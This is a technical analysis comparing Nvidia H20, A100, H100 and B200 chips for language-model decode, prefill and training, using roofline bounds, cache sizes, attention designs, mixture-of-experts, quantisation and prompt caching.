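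Even the H20's lead with 32 requests is less certain than it looks in the table. Liu treats the larger of the memory-read and arithmetic times as an optimistic bound, which assumes software overlaps the two perfectly, and their sum as the time with no overlap. With 32 requests, the range is 7.1 to 11.4 milliseconds on the H20 server and 8.4 to 9.1 on the H100 server, so the H20 is faster only if its software overlaps reads and arithmetic well. The rental costs that Yan and colleagues reported imply that the H20 generated text at about 95% of the H800's speed, which would fit within these ranges.

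Switching to FP8 changes the order of the servers very little. Storing the model's weights and caches in FP8 halves the bytes for every server. The H100, H20 and B200 also calculate twice as fast in FP8, so all their times halve. The A100 still calculates in BF16, so it becomes compute-bound on the 128 requests and takes 7.5 milliseconds. The H20 server still comes last because it needs at least 7.9 milliseconds by the single roofline.

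None of these bounds predicts actual speed. For instance, *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured an H100 reaching only 27% of its peak bandwidth when handling one request at a time.

### Whether the weights and caches fit

Before comparing speeds, an operator has to check that the workload fits in memory at all. According to *FlashOffloading* (2026), the usual serving software sets aside memory for the weights and for intermediate results and reserves the rest for the KV cache, and the caches of all running requests must fit in what remains. Ignoring the intermediate results, which are small, the largest possible batch is:

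largest batch = (memory − P·w_p) / (2·L·n_kv·d_h·s·w_kv)

Both workloads need 226 gigabytes, which all four servers have. The table shows how many requests would fit in the memory not used by the weights. The B200 figures use the 1,440 gigabytes that Nvidia lists for its eight-chip server.

| Server | Memory, GB | Free after weights, GB | Requests at 2,048 tokens | Requests at 8,192 tokens | Requests at 128,000 tokens |
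|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × A100 or 8 × H100 | 640 | 500 | 745 | 186 | 11 |
| 8 × H20 | 768 | 628 | 935 | 233 | 14 |
| 8 × B200 | 1,440 | 1,300 | 1,937 | 484 | 30 |

Single chips have much less memory to spare. The weights alone are too big for one A100, H100 or H20. Singh finds that one B200 can hold the weights plus 159,000 tokens of cache, assuming 192 gigabytes of memory. With the 180 usable gigabytes given in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*, it can hold only 122,000 tokens of cache, too few for a single 128,000-token request.

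A full memory also takes longer to read. In a memory-bound step, the chip reads all the weights and caches once, so a step on a full server takes at least the total memory divided by the memory bandwidth. This minimum is about 24 milliseconds for the H100 server, 23 for the B200 server and 39 for the A100 server. Each user of a full A100 server would therefore get at most 25 tokens per second, compared with 42 on the H100 server. An operator who promises faster generation than this has to leave some of the memory empty.

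The H20 server has 20% more memory than the H100 server, but at short and medium contexts its arithmetic is too slow to make use of the extra memory. By the stricter formula, an H20 server filled with 233 requests of 8,192 tokens would need at least 47 milliseconds per step and generate at most 4,900 tokens per second. An H100 server filled with 186 such requests could generate up to 7,800.

Long contexts reverse this. At 32,768 tokens, the H20 server would stay ahead of the H100 server up to about 98 requests, but the H20 server has room for only 58 and the H100 server for 46. Above roughly 22,000 tokens of context, the H20 server's bound is lower than the H100 server's at every batch size the H100 server can hold. Its advantage never exceeds the 19% difference in bandwidth and, as before, depends on good overlap. For this model, the H20 is best suited to long documents and long chains of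 reasoning, where memory runs out before the batch is large enough for its slow arithmetic to become the limit.

In some older models, memory capacity keeps batches so small that decode can hardly become compute-bound on any chip. How To Scale Your Model works through the example of Llama-2-13B, in which every query head has its own keys and values, on eight of Google's TPU v5e accelerators. At 8,192 tokens, each request needs 6.7 gigabytes of cache, a quarter of the size of the weights. The chips run out of memory beyond about 16 requests, but the arithmetic for the weights would not become the limit until the batch reached 240. A batch that large would need more than ten times the memory and raise the calculated output by only 22%, from 788 to 964 tokens per second, because nearly all the memory traffic would then come from the cache.

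### When decode becomes compute-bound

From calculations like these, Singh concludes that decode is "memory bound everywhere that matters". With BF16 weights, the weight part of a step reaches the H100's ridge point at a batch size of about 295 requests. At that batch size, the crossover context length of Llama-3-70B is only about 1,400 tokens. At longer contexts, most of the traffic is cache with an intensity of 8, which keeps the step as a whole below the ridge point.

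The argument depends on the ridge point being high. A step can become compute-bound only if the ceiling in the last row of the intensity table is above the chip's ridge point. Solving for the context length gives the longest context at which this can happen at any batch size:

longest compute-bound context = P / (L·n_kv·d_h·w_kv × (ridge point − 2g/w_kv))

For Llama-3-70B in BF16, this comes to about 1,500 tokens on the H100, 1,600 on the B200 and 2,900 on the A100. On the H20 it is 14,700, which covers much ordinary use. An H20 server also doesn't need an extreme batch to become compute-bound. It takes 43 requests with 2,048 tokens each or 84 requests with 8,192 tokens each, and the server has room for several times as many in the first case and almost three times as many in the second. So Singh's claim is wrong for the H20, as the workload of 128 requests already showed.

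The claim very nearly holds for the H100. With contexts of about 1,000 tokens, an H100 server would need to handle around 950 requests at once to become compute-bound. Their caches would fit in its memory, and a step would take at least 17 milliseconds, so a very busy service with short conversations could in principle reach that point.

Singh also writes that no realistic cache precision would make decode compute-bound. Storing the cache in 2 bits raises the long-context limit from 8 to 64 FLOP per byte, which is still far below 295. But 64 is well above 37, the ridge point of an H20 calculating in BF16, so that chip would then be compute-bound even at very long contexts with a large enough batch. In FP8, the H20's ridge point is 74, so it would stay memory-bound at those contexts.

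The claim also assumes grouped-query attention. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) calculates that latent attention, which DeepSeek uses, has about 15 times the arithmetic intensity, close to the ridge points of chips much faster than the H20.

Measurements support the attention part of Singh's argument. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) profiled several models at their largest possible batch sizes and found that attention saturated memory bandwidth while using a tiny fraction of the chip's arithmetic speed. Attention's arithmetic intensity was the same at a batch size of one as at the maximum.

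The weight part varies more, because a step can process several tokens per request. In speculative decoding, the drafting technique that Ant Group uses on its H20s, each drafted token adds another vector to multiply by the weight matrices. *PAPI* (2025) calculated rooflines for a model with 30 billion weights on an A100, with eight tokens per request. The weight layers became compute-bound above 32 requests, while attention remained memory-bound. In such a step, faster arithmetic speeds up the weight layers and faster memory speeds up attention, so neither "compute-bound" nor "memory-bound" describes the whole step.

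The batch sizes used in practice are disputed. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) argues that services rarely run 25 or more requests together because users would wait too long for each token, and that the weight matrices therefore stay memory-bound. Zhang and colleagues report some larger batches on Ant Group's H20s, where three grades of service run 12, 32 and 48 requests per chip and allow up to 30, 50 and 70 milliseconds per token. They also report that the H20 can't meet its latency targets at 64 or 128 requests per chip. The formula for grouped-query attention doesn't apply directly to their model, DeepSeek-R1, but the batch sizes show that a large service can have enough traffic to reach the H20's arithmetic limit.

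A large model can also fill an H20's memory before arithmetic becomes the limit. Liu calculates bounds for a model of DeepSeek-V3.2's type, with 671 billion weights, on 16 H20s at a context of about 8,000 tokens. If the software splits every layer across all the chips, each chip has to keep a full copy of every request's cache, and memory runs out at about 70 requests. Arithmetic would become the limit only at about 225. If each request's cache is stored on only one chip, there is room for 644 requests. By Liu's figures, arithmetic in that layout starts to take longer than memory access at around 390 requests, although exchanging data between the chips would probably take longer than either by then.

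## How model design changes which chip suffices

The decode calculations for Llama-3-70B apply to a dense model (one in which every token uses all the weights) with grouped-query attention. Most large open-weight models of 2026 have a different design. Design choices can change the arithmetic intensity of attention more than a hundredfold, enough to put an H20 ahead of an H100 for one model and far behind it for another.

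### Sharing the cache among heads

In multi-head attention, the original transformer design, every query head has its own keys and values, so the intensity is only 1 FLOP per byte in BF16, compared with 8 for Llama-3-70B's grouped-query attention. Zadouri, Strauss and Dao (2025), in *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding*, give a general rule for BF16 caches and long contexts:

attention intensity ≈ 2 × queries per stored set / m

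Here m is 2 if the cache holds separate keys and values, and 1 if the same numbers serve as both.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention does well on both terms. All the heads share one stored vector per token, which serves as both key and value. It consists of 512 numbers, called the latent, and 64 numbers that encode the token's position. Each head could rebuild its own keys and values by multiplying the latent by a matrix. The software instead multiplies the query by the matrix once and compares the result directly with the stored latents. This gives the same scores as rebuilding the keys of every earlier token at every step, which would take far too much arithmetic.

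Each layer therefore stores 576 numbers per token, or 1,152 bytes in BF16. In a DeepSeek-type model with 128 heads, each head compares its query with all 576 numbers and then averages the 512 numbers of the latent:

operations per cached token = 128 × (2 × 576 + 2 × 512) = 278,528

intensity = 278,528 / 1,152 = 242 FLOP per byte

This intensity is well above the ridge points of the H20 (37) and the A100 (153), and not far below the H100's (295). The rule from Zadouri and colleagues gives 256 because it leaves out the position numbers. In their tests, latent attention ran at 610 TFLOP/s on an H100. Attention with an intensity of 8 could not exceed 27 TFLOP/s on the same chip with any software.

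*A Deep-Dive Into the New Flash MLA Kernel* (Li and Liu, 2025) calls DeepSeek's attention compute-bound on the H800. The chip lowers its clock speed under heavy load, which cuts its practical peak to about 865 TFLOP/s and its ridge point to 258 FLOPs per byte. By the exact count, latent attention is still slightly below that ridge point, so it uses nearly all of the H800's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth at once.

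Meng and Pan found that changing how attention runs can reverse which of two chips is faster, even with the same weights. They modified latent attention so that it can run either in latent form or as grouped-query attention with 16 queries per set. In latent form, an H800 processed 261,300 queries per second and an H20-3e processed 47,400, so the H800 was 5.5 times as fast. In grouped form, the H800 processed 74,700 and the H20-3e processed 100,600, so the H20-3e was 35% faster.

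On eight H20-3es, the grouped form of a converted DeepSeek-V3.1 generated 22 to 35% more text at the same batch sizes. The converted model is not a perfect substitute for the original. Average accuracy on eight tasks barely changed (77.79% against 77.84%), but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 3.21 to 6.05.

The intensity of 242 also assumes that one chip handles all 128 heads, as in DeepSeek's own service. If eight chips take 16 heads each, every chip must still read the whole latent cache, and the intensity falls to 30. By the roofline formula, the H20-3e should then beat the H800. In Meng and Pan's test, however, the H20-3e was 3.3 times slower, probably because the latent-attention software used the chip inefficiently.

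Developers can also choose a model's arithmetic intensity to suit the chips they expect to use. The Chinese company StepFun (2025), in *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable*, describes a model in which 64 heads share one key and one value. With an 8-bit cache, the model's attention performs 128 FLOP per byte. StepFun deliberately set this a little below the ridge points of the A800 (a Chinese-market version of the A100) and Huawei's Ascend 910B. It calculates that the model's attention for a million output tokens at a context of about 8,000 would cost $0.040 on either the H20 or the A800 and $0.048 on the H800. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures are $0.128 on the H20 and $0.054 on the H800. These are theoretical costs from the developer of one of the models, and they assume every chip runs at its peak speed.

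Sun and colleagues offer some evidence that designing a model for a particular chip can improve it without slowing it down. They timed 1,942 small model designs on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a chip for robots and vehicles, and used the results to choose an architecture. The resulting model was as fast as Qwen2.5-0.5B, a general-purpose model, and had 19% lower perplexity.

### Reading less of the cache

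Sliding-window, sparse and linear attention reduce the amount of cache that a step has to read.

With a sliding window, a layer attends only to the most recent tokens. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro with a 128-token window in 60 of its 70 layers. At a context of 128,000 tokens, the model reads about a seventh of the cache it would read if every layer attended to the full context. The intensity of the 10 full-context layers is unchanged.

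Sparse attention picks out the earlier tokens that matter most for the current one. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which several other developers have adopted, a small component called an indexer scores all the earlier tokens, and attention reads the cache entries of only the top 2,048. The other entries have to stay in memory because they may rank in the top 2,048 for a later token. Singh notes that this kind of selection therefore reduces memory bandwidth use but not the capacity required.

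The indexer has its own cache. In Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the indexer has 32 heads of 128 numbers each. Raschka's cache sizes for this model and its predecessor imply that the indexer stores one 128-number key per token in each sparse layer, or 256 bytes in BF16. Scoring a token then takes 32 × 2 × 128 operations, which is 32 FLOP per byte.

The table compares three attention designs for one layer and one request with 131,072 tokens of context: grouped-query attention as in Llama-3-70B, latent attention with 128 heads, and the same latent attention with an indexer the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro's. The times are calculated lower bounds in microseconds. The time for sparse attention is the sum of the indexer's time and the time for the attention that follows.

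| Attention | Data read, MB | Operations, billion | H20 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query | 537 | 4.3 | 134 | 263 | 160 |
| Latent | 151 | 36.5 | 247 | 117 | 45 |
| Latent and sparse | 36 | 1.6 | 12 | 18 | 11 |

The H20 is the fastest of the three chips for grouped-query attention and the slowest for latent attention. Adding sparse attention makes the H100 about 4 times faster but the H20 about 20 times faster, so the H20 nearly catches up. Latent attention is slow on the H20 because it requires so much arithmetic, most of which sparse attention removes. Most of the remaining work is the indexer's scan of the whole context, which is memory-bound on all three chips. The gains are likely to be smaller in practice because the selected entries are scattered across memory.

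In linear attention, each layer keeps a fixed-size table of numbers, called its state, instead of a cache that grows with the context. The layer updates its state with every new token. In the simplest version, each update reads and writes every number in the state and performs about four operations on it. With 32-bit numbers, that is 0.5 FLOP per byte, which is memory-bound on any chip. But each update moves the same amount of data at a million tokens of context as at a thousand.

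Most models with linear attention are hybrids that keep some layers of ordinary attention. StepFun argues that these few layers can cancel out the savings. MiniMax M1 has full attention in only 10 of its 80 layers, but at about 32,000 tokens it reads 1.9 gigabytes of cache and state per step, compared with 1.0 gigabytes for StepFun's model, which has no linear layers. Newer hybrids partly address this by using latent attention in the remaining layers. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3 has 69 linear and 24 latent layers, and its cache grows by 27 KiB per token (1 KiB is 1,024 bytes), compared with 320 KiB for Llama-3-70B.

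DeepSeek's 2026 models instead merge the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), at a million tokens of context the larger V4-Pro needs 10% of the cache and 27% of the operations per token of its predecessor, V3.2. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a successor that combines compression with sliding windows and a hierarchical indexer. According to Raschka, its cache grows by about 3 KiB per token. A hundred gigabytes of free memory would hold the caches of about 240 requests of 128,000 tokens each for this model, but only two for Llama-3-70B. Because the chip has so little cache to read, decode speed depends mostly on reading the weights, even at long contexts.

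### Using a few experts per token

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token.

For a single request, this is simply a saving, since the chip reads 8 experts instead of 256. Batching helps much less than in a dense model, however, because different tokens need different experts. If the router spreads tokens evenly and at random, the average number of experts in use is:

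experts in use = E × (1 − (1 − k/E)^b)

In a mixture-of-experts model with 256 experts, where each token uses 8, a batch of 32 requests activates about 163 experts. The chip then reads each active expert's weights for only 1.6 tokens on average, whereas a dense model would use each weight for all 32.

In larger batches practically every expert is in use, and each one serves b × k/E tokens. The batch size at which the experts become compute-bound therefore rises by E/k:

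batch for experts = batch for a dense model × E/k

A mixture-of-experts model that activates 8 of 256 experts per token needs 32 times as many simultaneous requests as a dense model to become compute-bound. With BF16 weights, the threshold rises from about 295 requests to about 9,400 on an H100, and from 37 to about 1,200 on an H20. StepFun includes the shared expert in its count and gets a factor of about 28.

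Large services spread the experts over many chips, and each chip receives tokens from the whole group, so no single chip has to hold all these requests. The network that carries the tokens may then become the limit. StepFun calculated the smallest share of experts that a model can use per token while still letting the chips reach full arithmetic speed within 50 milliseconds per token. The share is 5.8% for the H800, 3.1% for the A800 and 0.7% for the H20. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 3.5%, so it would need 14 experts per token instead of 8 to keep H800s fully busy. The calculation assumes StepFun's own way of dividing the work, and StepFun acknowledges that DeepSeek's larger groups of chips ease the problem.

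By this measure, an H20 suits a model with many experts because the chip has little arithmetic capacity to leave unused. An H800 leaves more of its capacity unused but can still finish sooner.

A mixture-of-experts model has to keep all its experts in memory, even though each token uses only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes in FP8, which is more than eight H100s can hold (640) but less than eight H20s can (768). Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active per token. Even at 4 bits per weight, they would take up 1,400 gigabytes, so the model would need at least 18 H100s or 15 H20s, not counting memory for the cache.

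### Weights and caches in fewer bits

Quantisation means storing numbers in fewer bits. Hopper chips such as the H100 have no circuits for FP4, so an H100 has to expand 4-bit weights to FP8 or BF16 before multiplying. At small batch sizes, the H100 still gets the full benefit of the smaller weights. At 4 bits, the weights of Llama-3-70B shrink to about 35 gigabytes and fit on one chip, and the upper bound on speed for a single request rises from 48 tokens per second in FP8 to 96.

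The H100's disadvantage appears in larger batches. Halving the bytes without speeding up the arithmetic lowers the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit from about 295 requests to 148. Beyond that point, the advantage over FP8 weights shrinks, disappearing at 295 requests. Expanding the weights also takes some time, which the roofline formula omits.

The table gives the calculated number of requests at which multiplying by the weights becomes compute-bound, excluding attention. The brackets show the format each chip uses for arithmetic on 4-bit weights. The last column applies only to the experts.

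| Chip | Dense, BF16 weights | Dense, 4-bit weights | 8 of 256 experts, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 37 | 18 (FP8) | 590 |
| A100 | 153 | 38 (BF16) | 1,220 |
| H100 | 295 | 148 (FP8) | 4,700 |
| B200 | 281 | 281 (FP4) | 9,000 |

A B200 reaches its full FP4 speed only if both the weights and the token vectors are in FP4. DeepSeek-V4 stores its experts in FP4 but multiplies them by FP8 vectors. The DeepSeek-V4 report notes that existing hardware has the same peak speed for this combination as for FP8 alone, although future chips could make it a third more efficient. With this combination, the B200's figures in the last two columns would fall by half. For this model, a Hopper chip gets all of the memory savings from FP4, and FP4 wouldn't speed up the arithmetic on a B200 either.

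Quantising the KV cache helps some attention designs more than others. Storing the cache in 8 bits while calculating in BF16 doubles the arithmetic intensity of attention. For Llama-3-70B, intensity rises from 8 to 16 FLOP per byte, which is still memory-bound on an H20, so attention could run twice as fast. DeepSeek-type latent attention is already compute-bound on the H20, so the smaller cache only frees memory. Doing the arithmetic in FP8 as well would double the H20's speed on latent attention, but an A100 has no FP8 circuits. Singh finds that the quality loss from simple quantisation methods accelerates below 4 bits, which limits how far the cache can shrink.

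### Checking several tokens per step

In speculative decoding, the main model checks several drafted tokens in one step, using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle. Checking t tokens multiplies the arithmetic by t, but a dense model still reads its weights and cache only once. Arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte read, therefore rises by a factor of t for both the weights and the cache.

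Checking two tokens per step helps less when the chip is already close to its arithmetic limit. With two tokens, latent attention reaches 484 FLOP per byte and becomes compute-bound even on the H800. In Meng and Pan's tests on that chip, the second token raised the number of tokens checked per second by only 4% with latent attention, compared with 98% with grouped-query attention. On the H20-3e, the gains were 14% and 44%, respectively. These figures cover attention alone and include checked tokens that the main model would reject.

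StepFun warns that in large batches, each extra guessed token requires arithmetic in the feed-forward layers, even if the guess is wrong. Ant Group encountered this problem on its H20s at 32 requests per chip.

In a mixture-of-experts model, drafts can also increase memory traffic, because four tokens may need up to 32 different experts instead of 8. A single request therefore gains less than it would with a dense model. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) explains that each entry in a compressed cache depends on several tokens, so software that checks alternative continuations has to keep a consistent compressed history for each.

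Block decoding generates several tokens at once without a separate draft model. In *Set Block Decoding is a Language Model Inference Accelerator*, Gat, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models with 8 billion weights to fill in a block of masked tokens in any order. At each step, the software accepts the model's most confident predictions and runs the model again on the remaining tokens. With a cautious threshold for accepting tokens, the models needed about a third as many steps as ordinary decoding, with similar accuracy on most tests.

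But each of those steps does more arithmetic. With blocks of 16 tokens, the largest size used in training, and about 3 tokens accepted per step, the models would do roughly five times as much arithmetic per output token. With BF16 weights, a dense model's weight layers would become compute-bound at about 18 concurrent requests on an H100, 10 on an A100 and 3 on an H20. Block decoding is therefore useful on an H20 only when the chip serves very few requests at once.

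### Which chips suit the models of 2026

In models with grouped-query attention, attention still runs best on chips with high memory bandwidth. IBM's Granite 4.1, a dense model with 30 billion weights, has 4 queries per set of keys and values, so its attention performs 4 FLOP per byte. MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Meta's Muse Spark Open also use grouped-query attention, although sliding windows in most of their layers reduce the data it reads from memory. An H20 or H200 suits all three models for long contexts. With short contexts and a large batch, Granite depends more on arithmetic speed, because it uses all its weights for every token.

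Kimi K2.7 Code, released in June 2026, is the clearest example of a model that benefits from faster arithmetic. It uses latent attention in all 61 layers, without sparse selection. By StepFun's count, Kimi K2, an earlier model of the same size, needs half as many attention operations as DeepSeek-V3 for the same amount of cache. That implies about 121 FLOP per byte in BF16, which is more than three times the H20's ridge point but below the A100's. An A100 would therefore run this model's attention faster than an H20, and an H100 would be faster still.

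Most of the other large releases combine latent attention with sparse or linear attention, including GLM-5.2, Tencent's Hy4, Mistral's trillion-weight model of October 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. This removes much of the arithmetic that made earlier latent models slow on the H20. Large models also now use a smaller share of their weights per token. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists 5.5% for DeepSeek-V3, 3.7% for Kimi K3 and 3.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both changes favour chips with high bandwidth and plenty of memory, as long as traffic is moderate.

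DeepSeek-V4-Pro illustrates what "moderate" means. It uses 6 of 384 experts per token, so its experts need a batch 64 times as large as a dense model's to become compute-bound. With 4-bit experts and FP8 arithmetic, that is about 1,200 requests for a group of H20s sharing one copy of the model, and about 9,400 for a group of H100s. Memory would rarely keep the H20s from reaching that batch size, since 1,200 requests with 8,192 tokens each need less than 100 gigabytes of cache across the group. The H20s would process the experts faster than the same number of H100s below about 1,400 requests, and slower above it. These bounds cover only the experts and assume that the network does not slow them down.

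## Prompt processing, pretraining and other work limited by arithmetic

During prefill, a single prompt is often enough to keep a chip's arithmetic units busy, whereas decode usually needs many simultaneous requests. This is because the chip processes all of the prompt's tokens together in prefill. Training also processes tokens together, with millions in each step. Prefill and training therefore run faster on chips with faster arithmetic, and the H20 is slower at both than even the A100.

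### The arithmetic of a prompt

In prefill the chip reads each weight once and uses it for every token. With a prompt of s tokens and w bytes per weight, it performs 2s operations for every w bytes:

prefill intensity ≈ 2s / w

In BF16 the intensity equals the number of tokens, so by this formula a prompt of 295 tokens, less than a page of text, is enough to make multiplying by the weights compute-bound even on an H100. The real thresholds are higher because the tokens' vectors also pass through memory. Once a prompt passes the threshold, processing it together with others adds almost no throughput. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception because their experts need many more tokens to become compute-bound, so a service may have to combine prompts to supply enough.

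Attention adds a cost that grows with the square of the prompt's length, because every token compares its query with the keys of all the tokens before it. In the symbols of the decode calculation:

operations in prefill = 2P·s + 2·L·n_q·d_h·s²

Llama-3-70B needs 140 billion × s + 1.31 million × s² floating-point operations to process a prompt of s tokens. Patel and Singh call the quadratic term negligible for short prompts and dominant for long ones. For Llama-3-70B, the two terms are equal at about 107,000 tokens. Attention in prefill is also limited by arithmetic, because efficient software loads a block of keys and values once and uses it for many of the prompt's queries.

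The table gives calculated lower bounds, in seconds, for one Llama-3-70B prompt in BF16 on servers with eight chips.

| Prompt, tokens | Operations, trillion | Attention's share | 8 × H20 | 8 × A100 | 8 × H100 | 8 × B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 292 | 2% | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 8,192 | 1,235 | 7% | 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 32,768 | 5,995 | 23% | 5.1 | 2.4 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
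| 128,000 | 39,400 | 55% | 33 | 16 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

The longest prompt has 63 times as many tokens as the shortest but takes 135 times as much arithmetic. A user who sent the longest prompt to the H20 server would wait at least half a minute for the first word of the answer.

The number formats a chip can calculate in matter more here than in decode. Storing weights in 4 bits doesn't speed up prefill on an H100, because the chip still multiplies in FP8. A B200 calculating in FP4 has 4.5 times the peak speed of an H100 in FP8, compared with 2.3 times when both use FP8. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) reported that AI companies were trying to move prefill to pure FP4 for this reason, although models that mixed formats, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS, could use only part of the extra speed.

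Old chips can still process long prompts at a useful rate if the model has few active weights. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) tested a server with AMD CDNA2 chips, a 2021 generation without FP4 circuits. The model uses about 13 billion of its 284 billion weights per token. With 16 concurrent requests of about 16,000 tokens each, the server processed 10,263 prompt tokens per second. At two operations per active weight, that is about 270 trillion operations per second, little more than a quarter of one H100's BF16 peak. Unpacking the FP4 weights and sorting tokens by expert took part of the time. Doubling the prompt length lowered the rate by only 3%, as expected, because the model's compressed attention avoids most of the quadratic growth in computation.

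### Prompt caching

A service can skip much of its prefill by keeping the KV cache of text it has already processed. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so when a new prompt begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, the software can load the stored cache for those tokens and run prefill only on the rest. The match has to be exact from the first token, so if one word near the start changes, the cache can't be reused from that word on.

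Caching matters most for agents, models that repeatedly call tools such as a search engine and read the results. Each call to the model includes the whole history so far. Suppose an agent starts with 8,000 tokens of instructions and calls the model 50 times. The model writes 500 tokens per call, and a tool then returns 1,500 more. Without caching, the server processes 2.85 million prompt tokens over the 50 calls. With caching, it processes 81,500, or 35 times fewer. The model generates 25,000 tokens either way.

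The next table applies this to 16 such agents at different stages of their work, sharing an eight-chip server that runs Llama-3-70B in BF16. The times are lower bounds in minutes, calculated assuming that the server does prefill and decode in turn.

| Server | Prompt caching | Prefill | Decode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × H100 | No | 22.5 | 6.8 | 29.3 |
| 8 × H20 | No | 150.1 | 5.7 | 155.8 |
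| 8 × H100 | Yes | 0.8 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| 8 × H20 | Yes | 5.1 | 5.7 | 10.8 |

Without caching, the H20 server takes 5.3 times as long as the H100 server. With caching, it takes 1.4 times as long, because most of the remaining work is decode, where the H20 is slightly faster. Prefill still takes almost half of the H20 server's time, which is one reason some operators run prefill and decode on different chips.

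The amount of prefill left depends on the length of the tool results. A 1,500-token result keeps prefill compute-bound on all the chips above. Processing a 50-token result added to a 57,000-token context has an arithmetic intensity of about 91 FLOP per byte, which makes it memory-bound on every chip in the earlier table except the H20.

Caching also uses memory. The 16 agents' caches average 300 gigabytes in total, and the server has to store them while the agents wait for their tools. If it runs out of room and discards a cache, it has to repeat the prefill.

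### What happens in a training step

Training takes about six operations per weight per token because each weight matrix is used in three multiplications (Hu, 2026, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*). The forward pass multiplies the matrix by the tokens' vectors. The backward pass needs one multiplication to carry the error back to the previous layer and another to compute the gradient of the weights. Each multiplication takes two operations per weight per token. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active weights count toward this total.

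During training, developers process a very large number of tokens before each weight update. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a small model trained with 6.3 million tokens per step. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report from Nvidia, used 33.6 million in its tests with DeepSeek-V3, where groups of 64 chips shared the experts. On the newer of the two chips tested, each expert would receive about 8,000 tokens at a time if the router spread them evenly, far more than the few hundred needed to make the expert's work compute-bound.

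The optimiser's update is limited by memory bandwidth because it does only a few operations per byte, but it happens only once per step. For a 70-billion-weight model trained on 1,000 H100s with 6.3 million tokens per step, reading and writing the optimiser state takes less than a millisecond at full bandwidth, while the step's arithmetic takes almost seven seconds at 40% of peak speed.

Training, however, needs much more memory than inference. In a common arrangement, each weight has a 2-byte working copy, a 4-byte precise copy, a 4-byte gradient and two 4-byte running averages for the optimiser. At 18 bytes per weight, Llama-3-70B takes up 1,260 gigabytes instead of 140. The chips also have to store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass reuses. The Megatron Core report calculates 199.5 gigabytes per chip for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 chips, of which 131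 are activations.

When a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can't hold all the activations from training, the usual remedy is to discard some and recompute them in the backward pass. Recomputing whole layers adds about a third to the arithmetic, while recomputing only the parts that need the least arithmetic adds less than 5%. Spreading the model over more chips also helps, but the chips then have to exchange more data.

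### How many chips a large run needs

Because arithmetic is the main limit, a short formula gives a first estimate of the number of chips:

chips = total operations / (peak FLOP/s × share of peak reached × seconds)

The table is for a training run of 10²⁵ operations, about 1.6 times Patel and Singh's estimate for Llama-3-70B. The run is assumed to take 100 days at 40% of dense BF16 peak speed.

| Chip | Peak BF16, TFLOP/s | Chips needed (calculated) |
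|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 (FP16) | 23,100 |
| H20 | 148 | 19,600 |
| A100 | 312 | 9,300 |
| Ascend 910C | about 800 | 3,600 |
| H100 or H200 | 989 | 2,900 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 1,300 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 700 |

For work limited by arithmetic, the H20 is only slightly faster than the 2017 V100, though it can beat an H100 at generating text. The H200's extra memory bandwidth over the H100 doesn't help with this work.

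Measured speeds suggest 40% is realistic for a well-tuned run. Hu's figures for a model with 8 billion weights imply about 44% of BF16 peak. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports 368 TFLOP/s per H100 for DeepSeek-V3 and 1,048 per GB200, a B200-type chip that Nvidia links in racks of 72. At those rates, the example run would take about 3,100 H100s or 1,100 GB200s. But both tests used mainly FP8 and reached only 19% and 21% of FP8 peak. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently because they split the work into many small multiplications. In Nvidia's measurements, matrix multiplication took about 70% of the time in Llama-3-405B and less than 50% in DeepSeek-V3.

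An owner of slow chips could also train for longer. Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold per year since 2020, but argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. Over nine months instead of 100 days, the example run would still need more than 7,000 H20s.

### What the count leaves out

The formula treats 19,600 H20s as equivalent to 1,300 B200s. In practice the larger cluster is harder to use.

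Chips that train the same model have to exchange data. When groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different text, they must combine their gradients at every step. Chips that split up the model's layers or experts must also pass intermediate results to each other during the step. H100 servers typically connect eight chips with fast links, so a group of 64 spans eight servers. According to the Megatron Core report, sending tokens between experts would then take nearly half of each step with standard software. Nvidia's engineers hid most of this delay by running the transfers during other calculations, which required memory that they had freed by using FP8. On GB200s, fast links connect all 64 chips in one rack, and the delay mostly disappears. The next bottleneck was the CPUs that launch programs on the chips.

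The H20 has the same link speed as the H100 but a seventh of its arithmetic speed, so its links should limit it less. But the rental costs reported for AReaL-Hex imply that the H20 trained at about a ninth of the H800's speed. If that ratio held for the example run, it would need about 26,000 H20s instead of 19,600.

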